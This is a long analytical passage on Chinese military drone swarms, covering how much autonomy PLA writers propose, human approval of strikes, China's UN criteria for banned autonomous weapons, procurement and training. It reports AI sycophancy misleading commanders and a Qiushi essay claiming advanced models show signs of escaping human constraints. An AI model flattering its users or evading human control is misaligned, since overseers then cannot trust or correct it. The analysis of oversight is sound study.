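Other proposals need less autonomy than the word "swarm" suggests. In a 2022 article, two PLA authors and a colleague from a research institute imagined a command ship that directs uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles and collects everything they detect. People on the ship would make the decisions, but the arrangement has the usual weakness of centralized control.

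Writers at the PLA Navy's Dalian Naval Academy proposed in 2023 using drones to warn ships of incoming missiles, because the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying ten metres above the water. By the previous section's rule of thumb for radio links, a radar 20 metres up could detect such a missile from about 31 kilometres away, while a drone at 3,000 metres could in principle detect it from almost 240. They also wanted drones to watch the seas around Taiwan and jam Taiwanese radars. They called drones a "killer weapon", but a single drone could do the warning job while a person interpreted its radar picture.

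PLA authors have since given ships a larger role. According to ISW, a February 2025 article by staff of NUDT and a PLA aviation university recommends launching swarms from ships to provide fire support for a landing. A June 2024 article in *Shipborne Weapons* proposes using uncrewed boats to clear mines and obstacles ahead of the troops.

ISW itself expects the PLA to use swarms to wear down air defences in Taiwan or at American bases, so that more of its missiles get through. The drones in such a bee swarm are useful even if the defenders shoot them all down, because an interceptor fired at a drone can't be used against a missile. China has already converted more than 200 old J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones with automatic flight controls, according to a Reuters report that ISW cites. Aircraft like these could draw fire without coordinating, which makes them a cheap alternative to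 a true swarm for that job.

### A blockade

In 2024, PLA engineer Chen Huijie and colleagues simulated a blockade of an island using only uncrewed aircraft and missiles. Ditter reports that the unnamed island was roughly the shape of Taiwan and had many air-defence launchers, with enemy ships and submarines nearby. High-flying drones watched the whole area, smaller ones checked details, and others carried out strikes. Long-range missiles homed in on radio and radar signals.

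Sending more drones or better ones "did not necessarily yield better results". Once the force was large and varied enough to control the island and its waters, adding to it brought little benefit. The *PLA Daily* argument for quantity needs the same qualification. Extra drones help while the defence can still handle the attack, but much less once every important target is being watched or fired on.

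A blockade can work with fairly little group-level autonomy. It may last for weeks, and officers have far more time to decide what to do about a cargo ship than about a diving drone. Software could rearrange patrols as aircraft run low on fuel, while people decided which ships to stop or attack. Commanders would face more pressure to delegate decisions to software if mobile missile launchers appeared on the island for only a few minutes at a time. Chen's team gave such targets as a reason to use drones instead of crewed aircraft.

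### What PLA writers doubt

Not all PLA writers expect swarms to be cheap. The *PLA Daily* commentary of 12 March doubted that they would save money, citing the American military's multimillion-dollar drones. If each drone in a swarm carries a good camera, a jam-resistant radio and a capable computer, the drones may become too expensive to use in large numbers. Cheaper drones with less equipment may need more help from operators or pre-flight planners.

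Small drones are also slow, which gives defenders time. In 2024 Chinese authors proposed a layered defence that starts tracking a swarm more than 200 kilometres from its target. Defenders would jam the swarm and fire air-defence missiles at it between 200 and 50 kilometres out, then add microwaves, lasers and guns as it got closer. Drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take an hour to cross that first zone, 18 minutes to get from 50 kilometres to 5, and two minutes to cover the last 5. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover the whole 200 kilometres in about 13 minutes.

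Damage assessment is another concern, because a swarm can reassign tasks well only if it knows which ones it has finished. A one-way drone's camera stops when it hits, so a second drone or a satellite has to check the result, perhaps through smoke. If the group's software wrongly records a radar as destroyed, it will send the remaining drones elsewhere while the radar keeps working. It can also waste drones on wreckage by failing to register a successful strike.

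Communications are another weakness. Chinese specialists in Ditter's study wrote that a swarm without communications is of limited use or "even useless". Wu Minwen, who is otherwise enthusiastic, warns that an enemy might decipher a swarm's algorithms. If the enemy learned that the drones always attack the strongest radar signal first, a cheap transmitter in an empty field could draw them away. Wu recommends constantly changing the encryption and giving different groups of drones different codes.

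The war in Ukraine has deepened the disagreement over whether swarms are worth the effort. A *PLA Daily* article of 25 March 2026 acknowledged that jamming limits drones there, but argued that AI would overcome the problem and make swarms the next stage of uncrewed combat. ISW argues that the war has not shown this, since small attack drones flown by individual pilots still dominate the battlefield. ISW thinks the PLA may be interpreting the war in light of beliefs it held before 2022, but accepts that the PLA's approach could eventually prove better.

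The answer affects how much the PLA needs to delegate to machines. If cheap piloted drones remain better value, the PLA can expand its force by training more pilots, who can keep choosing the targets. If jamming makes piloting impractical, software that works without a link becomes much more attractive. ISW suggests watching whether the PLA trains pilots on a large scale and forms pilot companies within its ordinary brigades.

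## Who would decide when a swarm attacks, according to PLA writers

Chen and Stewart's April 2025 survey found almost nothing in the PLA's top-level strategy texts about how much autonomy drones should have. Lower-ranking writers have made many proposals, most of which put a person on the loop for strikes, so that someone orders or supervises the attack. Some writers go further and predict that autonomous swarms will be the main form of fighting.

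The lack of guidance from the top leaves open whether a brigade commander must approve each strike or may leave that approval to software. The strategy texts contain no rule on this, but secret regulations may.

### The commander's final decision

*PLA Daily*'s most consistent position is that a human commander decides. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles and found that the number explicitly giving the commander final authority over operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

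That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the newspaper's coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold over the same period, and articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so most of the rise comes from *PLA Daily* printing more about AI. Insistence on a human decision has grown about as fast as enthusiasm for AI, and perhaps slightly faster.

Lim counted phrases such as "the commander decides" rather than interpreting each article closely. An article about a general approving a campaign plan could count the same as one about a lieutenant approving a single strike, so the totals don't show which decisions the writers want to reserve for people. Lim treats them as evidence of the position the institution has been willing to authorize year after year, not of what officers privately believe.

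A much-quoted argument that AI cannot replace human decision-making in battle appeared on 31 December 2024, and English-language reports followed in January 2025. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports the author's view that AI works within limits set by its algorithms and often lacks originality, while a commander can improvise. The author adds that AI's reasoning is hard to inspect, and that AI cannot reflect on its own actions or take responsibility for them.

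Better software might be more inventive and easier to inspect, which would weaken some of these arguments. The argument from responsibility would still hold, because a military court can punish an officer but not a program. Lim found the same argument, that only a person can bear the responsibility of war, throughout the newspaper. Three weeks after the New Year's Eve article, the newspaper published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. PLA writers are already considering software far more capable than what the December author found inadequate.

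The December author preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with final decisions left to commanders. These two principles are easier to combine in a headquarters, where an officer picks from options generated by software, than in a swarm. An officer might order a swarm at noon to destroy a command vehicle, and at 12:20 the software might select one of two similar vehicles and attack it. The officer would have made the final decision only if choosing the vehicle counts as part of execution; otherwise, the software would have made it.

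The author also mentioned missile defence, where even advanced systems typically rely on a person for the final decision. But the crews of some close-range naval guns, such as the American Phalanx, can switch on a mode in which the gun fires at incoming missiles automatically, so the last human decision is to turn on that mode. A PLA officer could treat the release of a swarm the same way and still claim to have made the final decision.

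### Warnings and enthusiasm

Some PLA writers doubt that human control will last. An author in *PLA Daily* warned on 7 May 2020 that as AI spread from tactics to strategy, human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear. The author imagined a fully automated battlefield where software locks onto targets such as missile silos and aircraft carriers as soon as war begins, then designs fast and precise strikes. The enemy would have less time to respond, and both sides would be more tempted to strike first.

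The same author expected AI to be unreliable in combat. An enemy would try to break into the systems and feed them false data, and several AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with one another. For example, two swarms from different makers might each classify the other's manoeuvres as an attack. Such failures would make human supervision more valuable, but the speed of the fighting would also make it harder.

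Command decisions could suffer from bad AI advice even when people remain in charge. In 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a *PLA Daily* article whose author called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answers they want, a "severe threat" to the quality of those decisions. If an officer expects to find a headquarters in a particular wood, a sycophantic system might label a radio truck there as the command vehicle. The officer would then approve the strike, which would be recorded as a human decision.

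Other writers expect uncrewed forces to do the fighting while people support them. This view has some official encouragement. The Party's news network published an explanation of the 2021 five-year plan that said "future wars will be uncrewed and intelligent" (quoted in Ditter). At the Party's 20th congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper then ran a series explaining such forces to naval personnel. The series included *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), an article on the forces' advantages that an American naval institute translated.

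Xi's phrase is an instruction to build forces, and people can still supervise a force that is uncrewed. In a squadron of remotely piloted aircraft, for example, a person controls every shot. These texts therefore give weaker support for taking people out of the loop than they may seem to.

Many PLA writers fall somewhere in between. Iida found that they expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm, with AI taking part in command and complementing human officers. Some writers hold a related view, that the trend is toward on-the-loop command of uncrewed weapons. Both ideas are compatible with the newspaper's insistence that the commander has final authority, as long as the commander can still overrule the software.

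Industry already offers software that does more than advise. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes the Intelligent Precision Strike System, which the state arms company Norinco built and the PLA used in an exercise. The system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, devised strike plans and distributed firing information. Its use in the exercise does not show whether an officer had to approve the plan before the system distributed that information.

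### Command by intervention

In what PLA writers call "command by intervention," the commander sets the mission, software runs it, and the commander steps in only when something needs changing. The drones move from one task to the next unless someone stops or redirects them, whereas a unit under ordinary command usually waits for a new order after finishing a task.

Under this arrangement, a commander's silence in effect counts as consent to whatever the drones do next, even if the commander is distracted, wounded or cut off by jamming. A programmer can limit this by letting the swarm search without approval but requiring a person's approval before it fires. That combination would fit most of the proposals that Chen and Stewart surveyed.

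To intervene usefully, a commander has to notice a problem, understand it and send a correction before the drones act. If a swarm moves six drones from the north of a search area to the south, the software may have found a likely target or mistaken a burnt-out lorry for one. Both cases look the same on a map. The commander needs to know why the drones moved, and probably needs to see the image the software relied on.

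Commanders may also intervene too much. An officer who keeps pulling drones back to their old positions can ruin a plan that depends on their arriving together, and the software must then work out a new one. Command by intervention works best when the commander knows which of the software's choices to leave alone. Learning this takes practice with that software.

### Orders that a machine can read

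PLA writers have also proposed rewriting orders in a format that machines can process. An officer can tell a company commander to "destroy the enemy's headquarters and avoid the village" and trust that they both understand roughly what counts as avoiding it. Orders for software have to define such terms much more explicitly.

The form for an order to find and destroy a command vehicle might include the corners of the search area, a description of the target and the minimum confidence for a match. It would also need the maximum number of drones per target, the zones where they may not strike and the time when the order expires. Other boxes would cover whether a person must approve the strike and what the drones should do if they lose contact.

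Filling in those boxes moves human judgement to an earlier stage. If the officer sets the minimum confidence at 90 percent and the software's estimates are accurate, about one in ten matches at exactly that level will be wrong. The officer may not think about individual vehicles when choosing the number, but by choosing it accepts that some strikes will hit the wrong thing. A pilot looking at a doubtful image makes a similar judgement about one vehicle at a time.

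If an officer leaves the box for lost contact empty, the engineers' default applies, so the PLA might require officers to fill it in.

Machine-readable orders can also strengthen control. The software can reject an order that has no time limit or whose target is inside a protected zone, and it can record exactly who approved what.

### Four ways to coordinate a group

How the drones coordinate affects whether a person has a plan to approve. Designers can use central control, layers of leaders, auctions or votes, or emergent coordination, in which group behaviour arises from simple rules that each drone follows separately.

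| Coordination | How the group divides the work | What it leaves to a person | Public Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One computer or drone assigns every task | Approving or changing a single plan | A 2022 proposal for a command ship directing aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles |
| Layered | Leaders receive tasks and divide them among their own drones | Setting each leader's task and limits | PLA proposals for several layers of drones with people at the top |
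| Consensus | The drones exchange bids or votes | Setting the rules, and vetoing the result if there is time to see it | NUDT's "autonomous negotiation", as Xiang described it in January 2026 |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to its neighbours and surroundings | Choosing the rules, the area and the time | The Beihang hawk simulation, and CETC's aim of "interaction without communication" |

Central control is the easiest to supervise because the plan exists in one place. The computer can show it to an officer and wait for an answer before sending it to the drones. In a layered swarm, the officer may see that one group will attack the radars, but not which drone will attack which radar. That may be enough if the officer trusts the group's leader and has limited the targets it may choose.

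A swarm that works by consensus can also produce a list of tasks, but only after the drones finish negotiating. If they renegotiate every few seconds, the officer may approve a plan that is already out of date. One solution is to freeze the list of approved targets but let the drones keep renegotiating roles such as scouting and relaying.

An emergent swarm may never have a list of targets. Each drone reacts to its neighbours, for example by turning left when another turns right, and the attack develops from many such reactions. An officer can approve the rules in advance and perhaps send a signal to stop, but has no plan to inspect. This makes emergent swarms the hardest kind to reconcile with the principle that a commander makes the final decision on each target.

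The Chinese evidence is thin for all four coordination methods. When CETC announced in 2016 that its swarm had no central node, it was describing the radio network, and such a network can still carry orders from one planner. Xiang's description of the NUDT test is the best public sign of work on consensus, though Xiang is one of the researchers. The evidence for emergent coordination is limited to simulations and ambitions. Chinese engineers seem to be trying all four methods, and the evidence does not show that the PLA has chosen one.

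### How long approval takes

Approving each strike separately becomes difficult as a swarm grows. One Atlas operator is supposed to control up to 96 drones. If each drone made one strike and the operator needed 10 seconds to approve each, approving them all would take 16 minutes. For the 200 drones in the NUDT test, described in *1 soldier, 200 drones*, OODA Loop's summary of CCTV's report, it would take more than 33 minutes.

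Sixteen minutes is sometimes fast enough. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres in that time. If the targets are fuel tanks that a satellite photographed the day before, the operator could approve all 96 strikes while the drones were on their way. The delay matters most when the drones find moving targets on arrival.

Suppose the drones arrive three seconds apart, as they would if two Atlas trucks launched one after the other. By the time the last drone arrived, 285 seconds after the first, the operator would have approved 28 strikes. The last drone would have to circle for another 11 minutes, using fuel and giving the defenders more chances to shoot it down.

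More operators would help. Four could keep up with drones arriving every three seconds, but giving all 96 approvals within 30 seconds, so that the drones could attack together, would take 32 operators. A swarm that needs one operator for every three drones loses much of its advantage over ordinary remote control.

Commanders who don't want to add that many people have three options, one of which is to approve strikes as a group. If the 96 drones were attacking 12 vehicles with eight drones each, one approval per vehicle would take two minutes. A single approval for the whole plan would take 10 seconds, but would leave only about a tenth of a second per strike.

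Approval can instead be **selective**, with the software referring only doubtful cases to the operator. If it flagged 12 of the 96 strikes, the operator could again finish in two minutes. But the operator would never see the mistakes the software made with high confidence. If it had misidentified two ambulances as command vehicles in this way, both strikes would go ahead.

The remaining option is to drop the approval requirement and keep a human on the loop, an operator who can call off strikes. At 10 seconds each, the operator could examine 28 targets in the 285 seconds between the first arrival and the last, which is fewer than a third of the total. The other 68 strikes would go ahead unexamined.

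The 10-second figure is an assumption. An officer would probably need less time to decide on a strike against an isolated tank in a clear image, but might want several minutes and a second opinion for a vehicle beside a hospital. At 30 seconds per strike, deciding on 96 strikes would take 48 minutes. PLA writers who want a person to order strikes therefore still have to specify what one order covers.

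### China's five criteria

China has stated its official position on autonomous weapons in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

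- **Lethality.** It carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once the operation has started, nobody can end it.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

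China proposed a ban only on weapons that meet all five criteria. A designer could therefore avoid the ban by adding a stop command, even if the weapon met the other four.

The requirement for indiscriminate killing narrows the ban most. Few armies would want a weapon that attacks regardless of the target, because it might attack their own troops, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A swarm that targets tanks but often hits tractors by mistake is dangerous, yet it is not indiscriminate in China's sense.

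Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it was concerned that the criterion could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Swarms add a further difficulty, because the drone that identifies a target may be unarmed while another carries the explosive. China treats reconnaissance drones as harmless if they are outside the "killing chain", but two paragraphs later lists observation as part of that chain. Whether an unarmed scout counts may therefore depend on whether one judges the drone alone or the whole group.

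*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a 2018 Chinese statement that already used nearly the same five features to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. Under that definition, a weapon with only four of the features was not a lethal autonomous weapon. China's 2022 proposal added the category of acceptable weapons, so systems outside the ban could at least be regulated.

Under China's proposal, an acceptable system may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. This leaves a large gap between acceptable and banned systems, because a system avoids the proposed ban if it lacks just one of the five bad features. For example, the proposal does not settle what should happen to a swarm that keeps attacking tanks after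 jamming has cut off its operator. Such a swarm is outside the ban because it does not kill indiscriminately, but it is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it.

### Atlas and self-learning swarms

The answers below apply the criteria to Atlas and to the more advanced swarms that CETC hopes to build. CETC's aims include swarms that learn fully on their own during operations and groups of vehicles that make final decisions without human control. The answers treat these two as one future weapon.

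| Criterion | Atlas in the March 2026 demonstration | A future swarm that met CETC's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes, if armed |
| Autonomy | Probably not, since an operator was at the controls | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Unclear, as no account describes an attempt to stop it | Unclear, since designers could include a stop command |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it was looking for a command vehicle | No, since CETC wants better target recognition |
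| Evolution | No published sign of it | Yes, if the learning went beyond what its makers expected |

Atlas is clearly outside the proposed ban, but CCTV did not provide the facts needed to judge whether it is acceptable. The most important are whether an operator could have called off the drones during the final dive and what the drones would have done under jamming. A truck commander with full control at launch might have lost it all two minutes later.

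The future swarm could meet as many as four of the criteria in China's proposed ban and still escape it, because it would choose its targets. CETC can therefore pursue self-learning swarms without contradicting the proposal. But a swarm that made final decisions with no human control would fail China's test for an acceptable weapon. If CETC builds what its engineers have described, either the PLA will have to add some human control or China will have to explain what "always under human control" means.

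The criterion of evolution is open to dispute too. A swarm might learn during a battle that a certain radar switches off whenever drones approach from the east, and start approaching from the west. Its makers could say they had expected it to learn such things. China seems to recognize the problem, since it asked for more specific ways to evaluate both autonomy and evolution.

### Official positions since 2025

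China has since added little detail. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the treaty's members that November, supports further expert talks and the principle that military AI should be "people centered". It contains no new criteria for autonomous weapons and does not specify how long a person must stay in control of one.

The defence ministry used firmer language on 11 March 2026. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. In the ministry's English text, Jiang adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". In the Chinese text, which lacks that clause, he calls only for people to take the leading role (由人主导) in military uses of AI.

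The difference matters for swarms, because a commander who sets the mission and leaves the strikes to software could claim to have played the leading role. "Under human control" is a harder standard to meet, at least if it covers the attack itself. But the translators may only have added a familiar diplomatic phrase, so the English version should not be treated as a new rule for the PLA. Jiang was also answering a question about the United States. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, noticed an increase that spring in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI. Criticism of a rival is weak evidence of what the PLA would forbid its own officers to do.

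The treaty's members met again in Geneva in November 2026 without agreeing on binding rules. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Singaporean broadcaster CNA confirms in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. China's 2022 paper had proposed that each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, and for now the PLA can choose its own for its swarms.

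## How readily the PLA would let a drone group act on its own

No treaty or published PLA rule sets how much of an attack a commander may leave to software. The best guides are what the PLA would gain and lose by delegating, what it has asked companies to build, and what its units have practised. Here, a drone group acts on its own if it completes a mission after launch without a person approving the steps, whether because operators can't contact it or because they don't need to.

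### The case for ready delegation

Jamming is the strongest reason for the PLA to let a drone group act on its own. *Technology vs Mission Command* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by two US Army lieutenants, advises American commanders to jam PLA ground forces constantly and keep attacking their headquarters. If they did, a swarm that needed human approval to act would often be unable to get it.

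The commander has to decide before launch what the drones should do if their link fails. In an invented example, jamming cuts the link in 70 percent of attacks. With a working link, the drones hit the right target 90 percent of the time and otherwise hit nothing. Without one, they hit the right target 60 percent of the time, the wrong target 20 percent and nothing 20 percent.

| Order for a lost link | Attacks that hit the right target | Attacks that hit the wrong target |
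|---|---|---|
| Break off | 27% | 0% |
| Continue | 69% | 14% |

Continuing adds 42 percentage points of success and 14 points of error, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike does less than three times as much harm as a right strike does good. In an all-out war, a commander might easily accept that risk if the likely mistake is hitting an empty lorry. In a peacetime standoff, the risk would be far too great because one wrong strike could start a war.

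Jamming is rarely total, though. NUDT's 2023 test swarm restored lost links through neighbouring drones, and a commander can wait for a gap in the jamming or choose fixed targets that need no approval in flight. The argument that jamming requires drones to act on their own is strongest for moving targets and missions that cannot wait.

Speed is another reason to let a drone group act on its own, since a mobile missile launcher may leave its firing position within minutes, before an officer has looked at the picture and asked a superior for permission. But most of the PLA's small drones are slow, so people often have time to choose a target while the drones are on their way. The last few seconds of an attack happen too fast for anyone to supervise, but by then a person may already have approved the target.

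The number of drones also affects how much a commander would let the group do on its own. According to ISW, the PLA has been discussing since at least 2020 how a single command node could coordinate dozens of drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) describes NUDT's January 2026 test, which involved more than 200. One operator cannot approve every act of a group that size, but commanders can add operators or approve targets in batches. Larger groups therefore put pressure on commanders to give broader approvals well before they have to give up approvals altogether.

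The PLA last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam. Small Wars Journal describes its ground forces as turning to drones and AI to make up for officers who cannot quickly assess a situation and act on a commander's intent. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, similarly finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a quick way to make up for a lack of combat experience. It warns that junior troops might come to rely on language models in ways that override their training manuals.

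The PLA's inexperience also makes its software worse. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs to train military AI, such as classified pictures of enemy equipment and the electronic signatures of enemy radars. An officer who has never been in combat may also fail to notice when the software's assessment of a battle is wrong. Some PLA scholars disagree with the enthusiasts. Takshashila cites Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with a PLA armoured forces academy, who argues that winning takes initiative and creativity that only people have.

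Inexperienced officers who rely on software may keep the approval step but approve whatever the software recommends. Their inexperience is therefore a better reason to expect careless approvals than to expect the PLA to drop the approval step.

### The case against

The Party's first rule for the PLA is Mao Zedong's principle that "the Party commands the gun". The Party applies it even in rifle companies of the ground forces, where a political officer serves alongside the captain. The political officer can question the captain's decisions, which nobody can do with a swarm's software during an attack.

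The Party could instead control the software before launch. Officials could set the permitted areas, targets and time limits once, and every swarm in the PLA would follow them more uniformly than the Party can expect of thousands of captains. This works well for a strike on a known airfield, but less well when drones meet something the officials did not foresee, such as a hospital ship sailing among landing craft.

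The PLA also seems unlikely to let a drone group change a plan on its own because its command is centralized and does not let a captain do so. Bresnick, in *China bets big on military AI*, writes that this centralized decision-making may inhibit the PLA's use of AI decision aids. Small Wars Journal calls the modern PLA rigid and poor at independent action, and expects attacks on its headquarters to paralyse its units.

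But an army that plans its operations in detail may be quite willing to let machines carry out the plan. One old tactical principle that the article traces through PLA history is "four fasts and one slow". The slow part is meticulous planning, and the fast parts are approaching the enemy, setting conditions for the attack, exploiting a breakthrough and pursuing a retreating enemy. Following that principle, a headquarters could spend a week planning a swarm attack and then let the drones carry it out without further orders. The senior officers would see the software as executing their plan, even if it reassigned half the drones on the way. They might still refuse to let a swarm roam an area and choose what to attack.

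The article is limited evidence about swarms because it concerns infantry companies and its authors are junior officers in a rival army. They note that PLA soldiers improvised well with little guidance in the Korean War, so rigidity is not a permanent feature of the PLA. But they doubt that it has relearned how to train leaders who can improvise like that.

### Fear of losing control

Many Chinese defence experts fear that AI could lead to rapid and uncontrollable conflict, according to a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles described in CSET's *Could AI lead to the escalation of conflict*. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, lists political risk, bias and unreliable systems among the main obstacles to AI command in the PLA.

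On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning in an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

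In a shorter passage on war, Qing Yuan writes that armed forces are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that AI command systems are shortening the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could very easily escalate a conflict. The essay adds that international law is poorly suited to restraining autonomous weapons and leaves unclear who is responsible for war crimes.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing AI development. It also gives no instructions to the PLA. Its most alarming lines concern advanced general-purpose models, while a swarm that divides up work through simple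 auctions has no comparable ability to form goals of its own. The warning would apply more directly if the PLA put a large language model in charge of planning a swarm's attacks.

Three days later Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. "Involved" is at least as loose a standard as the "leading role" that China's defence ministry wants people to have.

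These statements make it somewhat less likely that the PLA will openly remove people from decisions to strike. They are weaker evidence against a secret wartime order to do so, because a government that sincerely fears losing control of AI may fear losing a war more.

### Blame, purges and obedient machines

If a swarm sinks a ferry, investigators might blame the officer who released it, the engineers who trained it or the official who certified it. That uncertainty could deter some officers from releasing a swarm, but it could appeal to others who don't want sole responsibility for approving each strike.

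The purges have made mistakes more dangerous for officers. Since 2023 the Party has expelled two former defence ministers and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Officers now have good reason to follow written rules closely. If the rules don't say what a swarm should do when it loses contact, a colonel will probably have it break off, but will probably obey a standing order from Beijing that requires it to continue. Delegation might therefore spread slowly if it is left to individual officers, but very quickly if Beijing orders it.

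Purges could also make the PLA's leaders more eager to rely on machines. Nouwens argues that if corruption continues in the senior ranks, leaders could seek AI command as a way around potential disloyalty. Software cannot be bribed or recruited into a faction, and it would carry out an order to fire on Taiwan without hesitation. It applies the same rules in every unit and can record its actions.

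This is a serious argument, but it supports a particular kind of delegation. A leader who distrusts colonels would want software that takes authority away from them and is controlled from the top. That requires strong links, central planning and a way for Beijing or a theatre headquarters to stop the drones. Once a swarm has lost all its links, the leader no longer controls it in any useful sense, because it is still carrying out its last order in a situation that may have changed.

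A leader who distrusts officers also has reason to distrust the machines they buy. Li Shangfu, one of the expelled ministers, had earlier run the department responsible for the PLA's equipment. If officials lied about test results to win a contract, a swarm might respond correctly to commands and still attack the wrong target. An enemy who broke into the swarm's network could also take control of the drones.

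The argument that machines are more obedient than officers is strongest when communications have failed and a leader must rely on either an officer on the spot or a preset program. A leader who fears that the officer will surrender, or attack without permission, may prefer the program. This preference makes sense for an attack on a known airfield, which requires little judgement. But using the program to search a crowded port would mean accepting a risk of gross error to avoid the risk of disloyalty.

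### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement documents are stronger evidence than essays because the PLA must describe what it wants in enough detail for companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. None was for a major weapons system. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes.

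The study contains little on swarms. It leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research and concentrates on command, communications, intelligence and targeting. One request it includes is for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). Others concern moving data within swarms that mix different kinds of vehicle, and coordinating autonomous systems with software that learns by trial and error and accepts feedback from people or programs.

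The first of these requests specifies a distance of 320 kilometres. By the rule of thumb for radio links, reaching drones flying at 100 metres from that far away would take a relay at about 4,600 metres, or a satellite. A buyer who did not plan to direct the drones after launch would have no reason to ask for this, so at least one PLA office wanted to keep directing a large group far from home. The request leaves open whether a person or a program would direct it.

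The targeting requests give a similar impression. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests concerned the first three steps, with a few on damage assessment. So the PLA was mainly asking for help with work that comes before a decision to strike. This is only weak evidence that it reserves the decision for people, because a request for software that fires weapons would more likely be secret or among the robotics requests that the researchers set aside.

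Decision aids, which analyse information and recommend actions, appear much more often. Some requests were for systems to forecast unrest and international crises from news and social media, and others were for help allocating resources or choosing targets. The paper suggests that the PLA may want such aids partly because it does not trust its officers' decisions. That fits the theory of obedient machines, but a decision aid advises a headquarters and does not have to control any drones.

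Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on these aids could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. If an aid wrongly identified a rival's exercise as preparations to attack, a general might launch a swarm in response. Even if the drones hit only their intended targets, they could start a war by mistake. Human approval of each strike would not help much if the people giving it had read the same false warning.

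The requests also cannot show what the PLA adopted, as the researchers acknowledge. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal*, which the same three researchers published in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, makes a bolder claim about swarms. According to The Decoder's summary, the documents show that the PLA is developing swarms that can independently identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. This is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but it does not establish that the swarms work, and it is unclear whether "independently" includes the decision to attack.

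### Swarms in ordinary units

If an army meant to rely on autonomous swarms soon, it would have to train ordinary units to use them. The clearest public examples of such training are still from 2021, when PLA exercises involved groups of 40 to 50 quadcopters and the 73rd Group Army's amphibious brigade also practised using a swarm ahead of an island landing. Quadcopters have shorter ranges than the fixed-wing drones in CETC's trucks and are less suited to attacks across a strait.

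The examples are evidence that soldiers outside the laboratories have handled groups of drones. No published account establishes whether software could reassign the drones' jobs or choose targets, so the examples are poor evidence of group-level autonomy. In April 2025 Chen and Stewart found no visible sign that any Chinese swarm prototype had reached full service.

Some newer evidence comes from a maintainer in an air force combat brigade that flies J-20 stealth fighters from Wuhu in Anhui province. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* cites the maintainer's claim that the brigade helped validate new methods for "coordinated penetration operations" by crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The institute judges that combat units began taking part in such work as early as 2024 and that the air force has probably made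 significant progress.

If that is right, a front-line unit has helped work out tactics, not just watched demonstrations. But a pilot flying near a few drones can direct them over a short link, so this needs much less delegation than sending out a swarm alone. The ground forces' "robot wolves" are also limited evidence of delegation, because people divided up the robots' work when they fitted the equipment. Small Wars Journal reports that a squad of the 76th Group Army trained with three of them, one carrying sensors, one machine guns and grenade launchers, and one anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons.

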